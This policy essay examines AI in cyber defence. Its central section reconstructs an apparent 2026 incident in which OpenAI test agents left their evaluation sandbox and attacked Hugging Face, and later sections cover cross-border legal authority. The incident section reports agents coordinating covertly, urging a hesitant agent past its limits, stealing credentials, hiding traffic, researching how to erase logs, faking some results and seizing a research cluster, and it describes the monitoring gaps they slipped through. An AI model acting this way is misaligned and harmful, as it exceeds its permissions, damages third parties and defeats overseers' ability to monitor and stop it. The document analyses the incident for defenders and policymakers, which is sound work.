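The organisations did fix every critical weakness, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Teams got the best results by giving AI models tightly limited jobs within a fixed sequence of steps, and how they used a model mattered more than which one they chose. This is good evidence for bounded tasks, but the conditions were easy. The teams chose when to search, no attacker was trying to mislead them, and the code was already public, so they needed few permissions to show it to an AI company. Sharing the hospital's private systems would involve more legal work. The second phase of the pilot will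 include closed code, which should be a harder test.

Finding flaws faster can leave an organisation worse off if it is slow to repair them. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record. A published patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. If attackers can then write an exploit in hours and a typical repair takes 32 days, a typical organisation is exposed for about a month after each patch, and the slowest organisations for longer.

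### The case that ordinary security still works

Some security professionals think concerns about speed are exaggerated. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that automated attacks are old. In 2017 the ransomware WannaCry spread between networks without human help and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand of them because it contained a kill switch. The program checked whether a certain web address existed, and stopped when a researcher registered it.

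Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack. British hospitals that hadn't installed it cancelled thousands of appointments. They needed to install the patch sooner far more than they needed a faster automated defence, and the same is true for attacks by AI.

But WannaCry couldn't change its behaviour. It had no way to detect why its copies were stopping, and the same kill switch worked everywhere. An AI attacker might have removed the kill switch and carried on. Defenders have years of experience with fast attacks, but much less with fast attacks that change tactics.

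In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) collects similar views from experts. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, argues that AI companies can monitor their agents, limit their permissions and detect strange behaviour, though this makes the agents somewhat slower and less capable. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, says the most capable models can't copy themselves across the internet because they need machines that exist only in data centres. His point is less reassuring about smaller models that anyone can download.

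Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, also warns against letting AI distract from other threats. He writes that Iran recently came very close to disrupting the water supply in parts of the United States with a cyber attack that had nothing to do with AI. He is just as critical of lapses in ordinary oversight. In three incidents during tests of AI agents, including one at Britain's AI Security Institute, people were not fully monitoring the agent in real time. Faster decisions would not have helped in those cases, because nobody had yet noticed that a decision was needed.

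The strongest evidence for calm is that the expected surge in attacks was slow to appear. Alexander Martin reported that by late September 2026, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The patches may have been working, attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools, or some attacks may have gone undetected. Companies announce their patches while intruders try to stay hidden, so a count of known attacks will always lag behind.

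The NCSC has since given more urgent warnings. In November 2026 it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, advice on attacks created with "agentic offensive frameworks", software for running AI agents as attackers. As the title suggests, the weaknesses are old, which supports the case for ordinary security, but organisations have less time to deal with them. *Cyber chief*, an NCSC announcement from the same month, warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. If that forecast is right, the hospital may have only two annual budgets in which to replace equipment that no longer receives patches.

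## What happened when AI agents attacked Hugging Face and people led the response?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's staff led the response and gave AI systems specific tasks. This is the closest thing so far to a trial of the proposal, though nobody planned it as one.

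The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. No person directed the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

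OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but many of them found a way to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behavior for METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, together with the safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages, of which about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI accepted the figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier public accounts had mostly described one or two agents.

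### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face published a short statement about the attack on 16 July and a detailed timeline on 27 July. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI released a technical report in August.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission | |
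| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test, and they let it continue | |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down | |
| 7 July | Tests of hacking ability resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 9 July | | First action that Hugging Face later traces, at 02:28 UTC |
| 11 July | | Agents enter its systems |
| 13 July | | Staff cut the agents' network access; last traced action at 14:14 UTC |
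| 16 July | | Discloses an attack by unknown AI agents |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | An alert about its own network starts an investigation | |
| 20 July | Realises that its agents attacked Hugging Face | Learns who was responsible |
| 21 July | Discloses its role | |

Neither company says exactly when Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on a Thursday and wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, after the agents had moved through its systems over a weekend. Staff therefore probably noticed on Monday 13 July, about two days after the agents got in. That is much faster than the 11-day median in Mandiant's investigations.

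OpenAI connected the attack to its agents nine days after they entered Hugging Face, seven days after Hugging Face shut them out and four days after the public disclosure. It then disclosed its role within a day, though no law required it to.

A Reuters report carried by CTech, *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, gives a slightly different account. Its sources said OpenAI staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, but the company realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI said the reporting contained inaccuracies but wouldn't specify them. The dates in the two accounts are consistent if staff realised agents had escaped a day or two before they knew where the agents had gone. Reuters couldn't establish what led OpenAI to check the logs, but OpenAI reports that an alert from its own monitoring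 on 19 July started the investigation.

The longest delay was inside OpenAI. The team that saw the messages in May and the staff who investigated on 27 June both knew important parts of what was happening. But OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. They fixed the faults they could see and let testing resume. The problem was similar to the CIA's handling of the cables about Mihdhar's visa, except that here everyone worked for the same company.

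Someone could have stopped the test on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that it wasn't necessary. A rule authorised in advance might have required stopping it. If wrongly stopping a test costs £50,000 in delays and a real escape costs £5 million, stopping makes sense once the chance of an escape is above about 1 percent. The chance is surely higher than that when agents are already operating outside their permitted area. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, 22 days after the first alert that led staff to the test.

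OpenAI's monitoring was also less thorough than it could have been. According to an anonymous OpenAI employee cited in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the company closely watches agents on its coding platform but runs evaluations on a separate system that it doesn't monitor by default.

### How the two companies made the connection

By 17 July, Hugging Face had a record of the attack but hadn't identified the culprit. OpenAI had the culprit's records but didn't know whom the culprit had attacked. It called Hugging Face that day to ask questions as a worried customer.

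On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials (passwords and access keys) among files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same outside storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

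Comparing two lists of stolen credentials is an ideal bounded task that a program could do in a second. But neither company had a reason to show the other its list until 20 July. If Hugging Face already had the server name when OpenAI called on 17 July, one direct question might have saved three days. A coordination body that routinely collected such details from AI companies and victims could have asked that question.

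### What people did and what AI did

Hugging Face used AI first to detect the attack. Language models sort its security alerts to separate signs of real attacks from routine noise, and several weak signs taken together revealed the intrusion.

People nearly missed the AI's warning. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the system didn't raise the priority of the alerts as it should have. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* adds that the warning never reached the staff on call. The agents had broken in on a Saturday. The AI had done its task, but the result didn't reach anyone who had to respond. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

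AI was more clearly successful at analysing the attack. Hugging Face gave AI agents the log of more than 17,000 events and asked them to work out what happened in what order, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. At one minute per event, an analyst would have needed more than seven working weeks to go through the log. Hugging Face says the AI did in hours what would usually take days.

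The list of credentials mattered most, because each one staff missed could have let the agents back in. A simple scan of the logs found only about a quarter of the exposed secrets, because the agents had disguised much of their traffic. The AI-assisted analysis found about four times as many.

Hugging Face's staff decided how to act on these findings. They closed the flaws, cancelled the credentials, brought in outside investigators and went to the police. They also chose to rebuild roughly a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies, according to a post for the training organisation SANS by Rob Lee, who helped write a review of the incident for security chiefs. The agents had left fragments of test code everywhere, and responders couldn't tell them from real malicious programs. An AI system could have kept examining the fragments for weeks. Rebuilding was expensive, but it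 meant nobody had to identify each one.

### Why commercial models refused to help

The analysis nearly failed because of the AI models' safeguards. Hugging Face first sent its records to leading commercial models, which it later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the models "refused a large part of that work". Investigating an attack means showing the model real attack commands, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish someone studying those commands from someone planning to use them.

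The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face.

The refusals expose a gap in the proposal. Hugging Face's staff set the aim and defined a sensible bounded task, but the company that ran the model could still decline it during an emergency. A supplier with no role in the defence therefore held part of the power to stop it. The responders' work also looked worse than that of the spies who misused Claude in 2025, because the responders needed to submit the whole attack, while the spies could show Claude one harmless-looking piece at a time.

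Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models, and the incident doesn't seem to justify AI companies helping anyone who claims to be a defender. OpenAI and Anthropic both give vetted security professionals freer access to their models, which is useful to people who apply before an attack. Lee advises defenders to test an open-weight model in advance, since requesting an exception may take too long.

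That advice suits Hugging Face better than most organisations. TechTrenches points out that hosting models is Hugging Face's business, so it already had the hardware and the engineers. The hospital in the running example has neither, so it would probably need the national coordination body to keep a tested model ready for its members, with an agreement already in place about sharing logs from patient systems.

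The choice of model is also political. A defender who refused to use Chinese models would have had one fewer option that week. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) uses the episode to argue that treating AI ties between the United States and China as a zero-sum contest could harm American security.

### Where the goals sat

The four questions from the start give very different answers for the two sides.

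| | Hugging Face's defence | The attacking agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the aim | Staff | OpenAI set the test; the agents turned it into an attack |
| Remembers it | Staff, logs and the reconstructed timeline | Shared messages and handovers between agents |
| Notices failure, changes course | Staff, using AI analysis | The agents |
| Can call it off | Hugging Face | OpenAI, which didn't know about the attack |

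On the attacking side, the aim outlasted individual agents. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that started the main message board passed its research to a successor with more resources because its own computing budget was running low. The successor then assigned jobs to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work again. This arrangement closely resembles the case file and staff handovers that the proposal recommends for people.

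OpenAI also wiped the agents' earlier messages when it shut down the compromised service on 5 July, but agents had built a new board by 8 July. OpenAI had trained the research model while the old board existed, so some of the habit was probably in the model's weights as well as in the notes.

Agents took on aims from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that recognised it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents risked spoiling their own test results by running experiments to get information that would help the group. Asking each agent about its task would have revealed little about what the group was doing.

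But the agents still had substantial coordination overhead. In one message, an agent complained that another agent's programs were blocking a shared queue and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause. The coordinating agent expressed concern about duplicated effort.

The group also spent days on a mistake. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents had a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They kept going because they had read that the scoring program would also check how they obtained each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face couldn't have improved their scores. Hundreds of copies of the same model had passed around this false belief without correcting it. Lee recommends that defenders exploit a similar weakness by planting fake credentials and decoy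 systems, which agents have trouble telling from real ones.

### How much credit the response deserves

Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems without using an autonomous AI to pursue them, but it had some luck. The attack seems to have been shrinking before staff ended it. Traced actions fell from about 320 an hour on 11 July to 160 on the 12th and 80 on the 13th, although this count covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July but couldn't establish why.

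Shutting the agents out did not stop them. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch the agents off. From 13 to 19 July, agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network, and on the last day they gained full control of a research cluster there.

The agents were also a mild opponent, because none of the goals attributed to them required destroying anything. Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal test answers, and OpenAI also names the search for solutions as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Forlini reports that the agents ran every destructive command they tried on Hugging Face's cloud systems as a simulation. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests.

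An attacker who wanted to do damage would have had time to do it. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running their first commands on a single server process to having administrator-level control of several groups of servers. Staff didn't cut them off until more than a day later. At the power company, a delay that long could have given an attacker time to cause a blackout.

The agents disguised their traffic and researched extensively how to fake or delete the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some small-scale faking. But the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than Hugging Face's investigators, and they left enough evidence for people to reconstruct most of what happened. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, split over three visits, and had to rely heavily on AI tools they call "often-unreliable"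 to read it all in that time.

Both companies also wanted to know the truth, and they could call each other. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. If the attacker were a criminal running a downloaded model, there might be nobody to call. Defense One (2026) notes that leading companies' products are generally only a few months ahead of open-weight models, so attackers of that kind may appear soon.

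Less capable victims might not have noticed the attack. TechTrenches reports that after the incident, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had reached the internet and compromised a real organisation. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed.

A standing defensive agent might have reacted on the Saturday, when nobody at Hugging Face did. A working pager would have achieved much of this, and so would a rule that isolated the affected servers until a person had looked at them. A stronger argument for an autonomous pursuer is that it could have followed the trail from Hugging Face to wherever the agents were coming from. People did some of this too. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved logs from a machine the agents had taken over as a base, and it reconstructed the attack partly from those logs. A customer of a third firm, Modal,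 was renting the machine.

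## When may defenders act on machines in other countries?

Defenders sometimes follow an attacker outside their own network, as Hugging Face did when it retrieved logs from a machine the agents had taken over. They soon need permission from the machine's owner or from a court in the country where the machine is located. Without it, they may be committing the same crime as the intruder.

Suppose the power company is in the United States, and investigators discover that its AI attacker runs on three rented servers, one each in the United States, France, and a country that ignores American requests. Each server holds a full copy of the AI system, and if one copy stops responding, any other can rent a replacement server within an hour. The copies hide their traffic by sending it through hundreds of infected home routers across the United States.

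Defenders have to shut down all three servers running this attacker within the same hour, so they must wait for the last country's permission. If they shut down the American server on Monday morning and the French one on Thursday, the surviving copies will have replaced the American one by Monday lunchtime.

### What the power company may do itself

A company may block addresses, cancel passwords and switch off machines on its own network. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US computer-crime law, makes it an offence to break into someone else's computer, with no exception for victims retaliating against an attacker. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017 would have given companies a legal defence for entering an attacker's machine to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack, but it did not pass.

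But the attacker only rents its server. The hosting company owns the machine and needs no court order to suspend a customer who breaks its terms. This could take an hour if its staff believe the power company's report, but they may hesitate because the report comes from a stranger and the customer may be innocent. The power company can also sue. Since 2010, Microsoft has repeatedly won court orders that let it take over internet addresses used by botnets, though these orders bind only companies that an American court can reach.

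A quick suspension could destroy evidence about the other two servers, so investigators would want a copy of the disk first. Federal law requires an American provider to preserve its records for 90 days if the government asks, which gives prosecutors time to apply for a court order.

### What the FBI may do with a warrant

The FBI can get an ordinary search warrant for the American server, by telephone if the case is urgent. Getting a warrant for the routers is harder because they belong to innocent people all over the country. Until December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure mostly limited a judge to approving searches within one of the country's 94 federal court districts. Now one judge can approve remote searches of damaged computers in five or more districts, or of a computer whose location somebody has hidden by technical means.

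The FBI used a warrant to clean up private machines in 2021, after hackers whom Microsoft linked to China had broken into many thousands of mail servers. The hackers left behind web shells, small programs that let them return. Microsoft released patches on 2 March, and many owners cleaned their own machines. On 9 April, a federal judge in Texas allowed the FBI to remove one hacking group's remaining web shells from hundreds of American servers. Agents used the hackers' passwords to get in, copied each web shell as evidence and had the server delete it. They didn't fix the flaw or look for other malware, and most owners learned of the operation only afterwards.

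A larger clean-up, which ended in January 2025, targeted PlugX, malware that a Chinese-backed group had used to steal files. Courthouse News reports that the French security company Sekoia found the server controlling the infected machines in September 2023, and that French police had taken control of it by July 2024. PlugX contained a command to delete itself. According to the Justice Department, the FBI checked that the command did no harm, then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024. By the time the last expired on 3 January 2025, the command had removed PlugX from 4,258 American computers and networks. Nextgov reports in *FBI deleted Chinese malware from 4,200 US computers* (2025) that internet providers told the owners about the clean-up.

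French police led the international operation but left the American machines to the FBI and the American courts. The FBI was just as careful about borders when it removed malware from old routers that the Chinese-linked group Volt Typhoon was using to hide. Yamaguchi (山口, 2025), in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*, a study for Japan's defence ministry of how international law applies to such operations, reports that the FBI used the botnet's own communications to find infected routers and selected only those in the United States. The FBI tested its commands on the affected Cisco and Netgear models and blocked reinfection in a way that owners could undo by restarting the router.

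About 11 months passed between Sekoia's discovery and the first American warrant for PlugX, so American judges can't have caused most of the delay. In the power company's case, a warrant for the American server might take hours, but cleaning the routers might take weeks, mainly because somebody has to make sure the command won't cut off hundreds of households.

### Soldiers and spies

An American warrant doesn't authorise the FBI to break into the server in the third country. The military's Cyber Command can operate abroad under Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. Intelligence agencies work under Title 50, which requires the president to approve each covert action in writing and inform Congress. A 2018 law treats secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity, which exempts them from those requirements.

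Deleting a copy of the AI from the third server needs different approvals depending on who does it. Like the pre-2001 "wall", this division of authority protects against abuse but can leave officials unsure who is allowed to act.

The 2018 law also approves proportionate cyber operations against ongoing campaigns of attack by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. It does not mention AI systems that work for none of these countries. The president's broader powers would probably cover operations against such a system, but lawyers would have to settle the question during an attack unless they had done so beforehand.

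### Asking France

The formal way to get evidence from France is mutual legal assistance. An American prosecutor sends a request to the Justice Department, which passes it to the French authorities. They obtain the evidence under French law and send it back. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests from other countries. A year later, a committee of the countries in the main cybercrime treaty found that responses normally took six to 24 months.

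These figures are old, and they measure requests for evidence rather than for urgent help. French police can move much faster by opening their own case, since the attacker is using a machine on French soil. If the French server belongs to an American company, the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets an American court order that company to hand over the data stored on it, but it doesn't let American agents break into the machine.

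The main treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, covers both countries. It had 82 parties in June 2026, and 13 more countries had been invited to join, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Each party keeps a contact point open at all hours, so an American officer could call the French one tonight and ask France to preserve the server's data for at least 60 days, which would save the evidence but not stop the AI.

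A second protocol to the convention would speed up requests. Investigators could ask foreign companies directly for a customer's details, and police could get stored data quickly when someone's life or safety was in imminent danger. A threat to cut the hospital's power would count as an emergency, but the theft of a contractor's password might not. Outside emergencies, a government could take 45 days to pass an order to a company, which would then have 20 days to hand over the customer's details.

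The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. By November 2026, 52 countries had signed but only four had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. The United States and France have signed but not ratified, so another country's ratification would not help the power company.

### The UN's new convention

A newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, could reach countries outside the Budapest system. It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 and takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories but only three ratifications on 4 December 2026. The three ratifications came from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in the Dutch government's treaty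 database.

China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have all signed, but the United States has not. Russia first pushed for the treaty, and civil society groups and large technology companies worried during the negotiations about how governments might use it. In January 2026, states failed to agree on rules for the conference that will oversee it, partly because they disagreed about the role of outside groups, as Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

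If the convention were in force and both the United States and the third country had joined, the American officer would have a contact there, and the country would be obliged to cooperate in many cases. But the convention gives no state the right to enforce its laws on another's territory, and a government that wanted to stall could keep asking for more evidence until the attacker had moved.

### Would deleting the third copy be lawful?

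If the attack killed people or wrecked equipment on the scale of a missile strike, the United States could claim self-defence. Few cyber attacks have come near that level. For lesser attacks, the argument starts with sovereignty, a state's right to control what happens on its own territory.

The best-known guide is the *Tallinn Manual*, which international lawyers wrote at the invitation of a NATO-backed research centre in Estonia. It isn't binding, and states disagree with it and with one another:

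| Who | Does deleting the AI from the third server violate sovereignty? |
|---|---|
| Most *Tallinn Manual* experts | It depends on the effects, but police work on foreign soil without consent does |
| Germany and Canada | Not if the effects are negligible |
| Britain | Not by itself, because sovereignty creates no separate rule for cyber operations |
| African Union | Yes, because any unauthorised access by a state does |
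| China | Yes, because unauthorised entry into a network does |

The manual's second edition, published in 2017, discusses a very similar case, in which police take over a botnet's control servers in another country to gather evidence without that country's consent. The manual says this violates the country's sovereignty even if the police break nothing, because law enforcement there belongs to the local authorities. On that view, a careful FBI operation could be unlawful where an equally careful military one might not be.

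In practice, the view of the country hosting the server matters most, since that country will decide how to respond. Yamaguchi concludes that a government acting abroad can't rule out being accused of violating sovereignty, so it needs a legal excuse ready.

One excuse is a countermeasure. A state that suffers an unlawful act by another state may temporarily break its own obligations in return, as long as its response is proportionate and does not involve force. If the third country's intelligence service were running the AI and had sabotaged the grid, the United States could probably delete the AI as a countermeasure.

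The other excuse is necessity, which allows a state to infringe another's rights to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. It can apply even when the other state has done nothing wrong, which makes it both useful and easy to abuse. States have traditionally invoked it over oil spills and other environmental damage. Germany accepts that necessity could justify active measures against a cyber attack in limited circumstances. A panel advising the Japanese government thought it would be easier to use than countermeasures, because it doesn't require proof that another state broke the law.

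### An attacker with no state behind it

Suppose a private company lost control of the AI months ago and nobody runs it now. It pays for its servers with stolen money. Under international law, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for people who act on its instructions or under its control. A company that loses an AI system by accident normally falls into neither group, and the AI can't be held responsible instead because it is not a legal person.

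Each legal ground then looks different:

| Ground for acting on the third server | What it requires | With no state behind the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Agreement from the country | Works, but this country refuses |
| Self-defence | An attack on the scale of an armed one | States dispute whether it applies |
| Countermeasure against the attacker's state | An unlawful act by that state | Unavailable |
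| Countermeasure against the host country | Proof that it knew of the attack and failed to act | Possible, but disputed |
| Necessity | Grave and imminent danger, and no other way to avert it | Available, but narrow |

The fourth row rests on due diligence, a state's duty to stop its territory from being used as a base for attacks on others. The United States could send the third country its evidence and ask it to suspend the server by a deadline. If the country knew about the attack, could have stopped it and did nothing, it would be at fault, and a countermeasure might be lawful. Quite a few states accept such a duty, but Britain and Israel have doubted that it is binding in cyberspace. Someone in that government who wanted to help the attacker could also pass on the warning.

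Necessity is the best ground for acting against a stateless AI because it doesn't require showing that anyone is responsible for the danger. But its conditions are hard to meet in the power company's case. Electricity is clearly an essential interest, but the danger must also be imminent. It is if the AI controls the circuit breakers, but probably not if investigators have found an unknown program and can't tell what it does. Yamaguchi thinks that malware in regular contact with its controller might meet this condition, because the attacker could trigger it at any moment.

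The hardest condition to meet is that deletion must be the only way to prevent the harm. If the power company can save itself by blocking the attacker's traffic, the United States can't easily claim that it had to enter the third server, even if the same AI is likely to attack a hospital next week. The excuse fits a single emergency much better than a long campaign. A state that contributed substantially to the danger also loses the excuse, so a victim that failed to install a well-known patch weakens its government's case.

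Criminal law may have a similar gap. The part of Rule 41 that covers computers in many districts applies to investigations of a particular hacking offence, which requires a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. The offences in the Budapest Convention also require intent. If the AI escaped by accident, perhaps nobody committed any of these offences.

A judge would probably still grant the first warrant, because police need only probable cause and nobody knows early in an investigation whether a person is behind the attack. But the more clearly investigators showed that no human intended the attack, the weaker their basis for the next warrant might become. Legislators could fix this by adding a power that depends on the danger a machine poses rather than on somebody's guilt.

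### Japan's emergency power

Japan's parliament passed two laws in May 2025 that let police and the military enter computers used in an attack and neutralise the threat, for example by deleting harmful programs. The programme began operating on 1 October 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). Attacks from foreign machines were the main reason for it. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that 99.4 percent of the attack traffic Japanese agencies observed in 2024 came from addresses abroad, although an address may belong to a relay whose owner had no part in the attack.

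Japanese police get their power to act on machines in other countries from the law on police duties rather than from criminal procedure. In *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*, the engineer Jxck (2026) compares it to an officer's power to enter a house after hearing screams. Police need no warrant, but they must believe that leaving the machine alone could cause serious harm to life, body or property, and that the need is urgent. An independent committee approves the action beforehand or, if there is no time, reviews it afterwards. The power does not depend on finding a guilty person, so it would suit an escaped AI better than an American warrant does.

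Acting on a foreign server requires more steps. Under guidelines from Japan's National Security Council (国家安全保障会議), *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), the council first reviews a plan for responding to the whole series of attacks. Police or soldiers then consult the foreign minister and seek the committee's approval for the action itself. Once a plan exists, ministries are to coordinate in advance so that the action can follow quickly. The action is partly pre-authorised, since senior ministers settle the strategy before anyone chooses a particular server.

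Nobody outside the government can yet say how quickly this works, and Jxck expects the authorities to keep individual operations secret. Japan will also at first act without some of the information it planned to have, because its powers to collect communications data may not start until November 2027. *New Legislation Signals Japan's Shift to "Active" Cyber Defense* identifies staffing as the biggest obstacle.

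Companies still have no right to hack back. When the internet company GMO asked for active defence after an attack in October 2026, Jxck pointed out that victims can report a crime but can't order the police response, just as a burglary victim can't order a roadblock.

The domestic law doesn't settle whether international law allows Japan to act abroad. The government has told parliament that it expects operations to do only the minimum necessary, without physically damaging a server or seriously disrupting its normal work. But a senior official compared the power to striking enemy bases, according to テレ朝NEWS (TV Asahi), *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026). Japan Press Weekly's *Gov't strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) warns that acting on a foreign server could count as a pre-emptive act of war. Another government deciding how to react might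 give more weight to the official's comparison than to the assurances to parliament.

### Help by invitation

US Cyber Command has also avoided the problem of sovereignty, by working at the host country's invitation. In its "hunt forward" missions, American specialists search a partner country's networks for intruders alongside local staff. The host learns who is inside its systems, and the Americans learn about methods that the same attackers may use against them. Cyber Command's chief told Congress that its teams went on 22 such missions in 17 countries in 2023. One team arrived in Ukraine in December 2021 and worked there for more than two months before Russia's full-scale invasion.

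An invitation gives clear consent, but the two governments have to agree on which networks the visitors may see and what they may take home. Before a crisis, this can work well. An invitation would help if the AI's next server were in a small friendly country with few specialists of its own, but not if the country refused to give one. Permission to hunt on a partner's network also doesn't include permission to attack the servers the intruder came from.

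### What the limits cost and what they prevent

An AI attacker has no reason to respect these rules. If it moved each copy to a new server every day, even a request that France answered in three days would lead police to a server the copy had already left. In ten months, one copy would have used about 300 servers. The attacker could also choose servers in countries with slow courts or bad relations with the United States.

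But the rules also prevent serious mistakes. If investigators are 95 percent sure about each of 40 servers and delete files from all of them, they should expect to hit two innocent machines. Even the right server may hold other people's work. When Cyber Command attacked Islamic State's online material, it found the group's files on servers that also held civilians' data, and its planners had to show that they could hit only the group's files. An AI that understood how defenders choose targets might deliberately move into a clinic's server or leave a false trail to a rival government.

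Escalation is a more serious danger. Officials in the third country might notice an American intruder on a local server before they noticed the AI. They might have only minutes to guess whether the Americans were removing a program or preparing an attack. The United States would face the same problem if Chinese police deleted programs from servers in Virginia. Because the United States hosts many of the world's servers, it benefits when other countries ask before acting on them.

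The rules also make someone accountable for the action. The FBI had to explain to a judge what its commands would do to other people's computers. Japan's committee reviews each operation, though the public may never hear about it. Without such checks, an agency could use the fight against a rogue AI as an excuse to enter any machine it wanted to.

These benefits justify keeping the ban on private counter-hacking and the requirement for approval by a court or an independent reviewer, especially because a prepared warrant adds so little delay. The long waits occur mostly between countries and within the agencies that prepare an operation, so reform there could help the power company most.

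### Which delays could consent in advance remove?

These times are rough estimates for the three-country case. They assume that investigators already have good evidence:

| Step | Who may act | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the American server | Hosting company | Hours or days | Minutes |
| Search it | FBI, with a warrant | Hours | Hours |
| Clean the American routers | FBI, with one warrant | Weeks or months | Days |
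| Suspend the French server | French host or police | Days | An hour or two |
| Get evidence formally from France | French authorities | Months | Weeks, or hours in an emergency |
| Stop the third copy | Its host or government; the United States only with a legal excuse | Perhaps never | Still uncertain |

Contracts could make forced entry less necessary on the first server, because its owner would have agreed to act in advance. A hosting company could agree to suspend a customer for four hours when a recognised response team sends a signed report with specified evidence. The customer would accept this when renting the machine and could appeal immediately. An expert group advising the Japanese government said in 内閣官房's *テーマ別会合「アクセス・無害化措置」（第１回）議論の概要* that officials need to know where cooperation with hosting and cloud companies ends and forced entry begins.

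To prepare, the FBI can keep a set of common router models and test its commands on them before any attack. It can then show a judge the results.

Shipping law offers a model for France. Under a 2004 agreement, Liberia has two hours to respond after it acknowledges an American request to board a Liberian ship suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. If it doesn't respond in that time, the Americans may board. France and the United States could make a narrower agreement about servers. A request supported by the kind of evidence both countries had agreed on would take effect after an hour unless a French officer objected. The French hosting company would carry it out, so no American would access the server. France would want the same right over American servers.

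Such an agreement should probably allow only a short suspension, with a copy of the disk kept safe, and leave searching and deletion to the courts. An innocent customer suspended by mistake would then lose a few hours of service. The agreement would also need a rule for attackers that have no human owner, because officials might otherwise spend the hour arguing about whether a crime had taken place.

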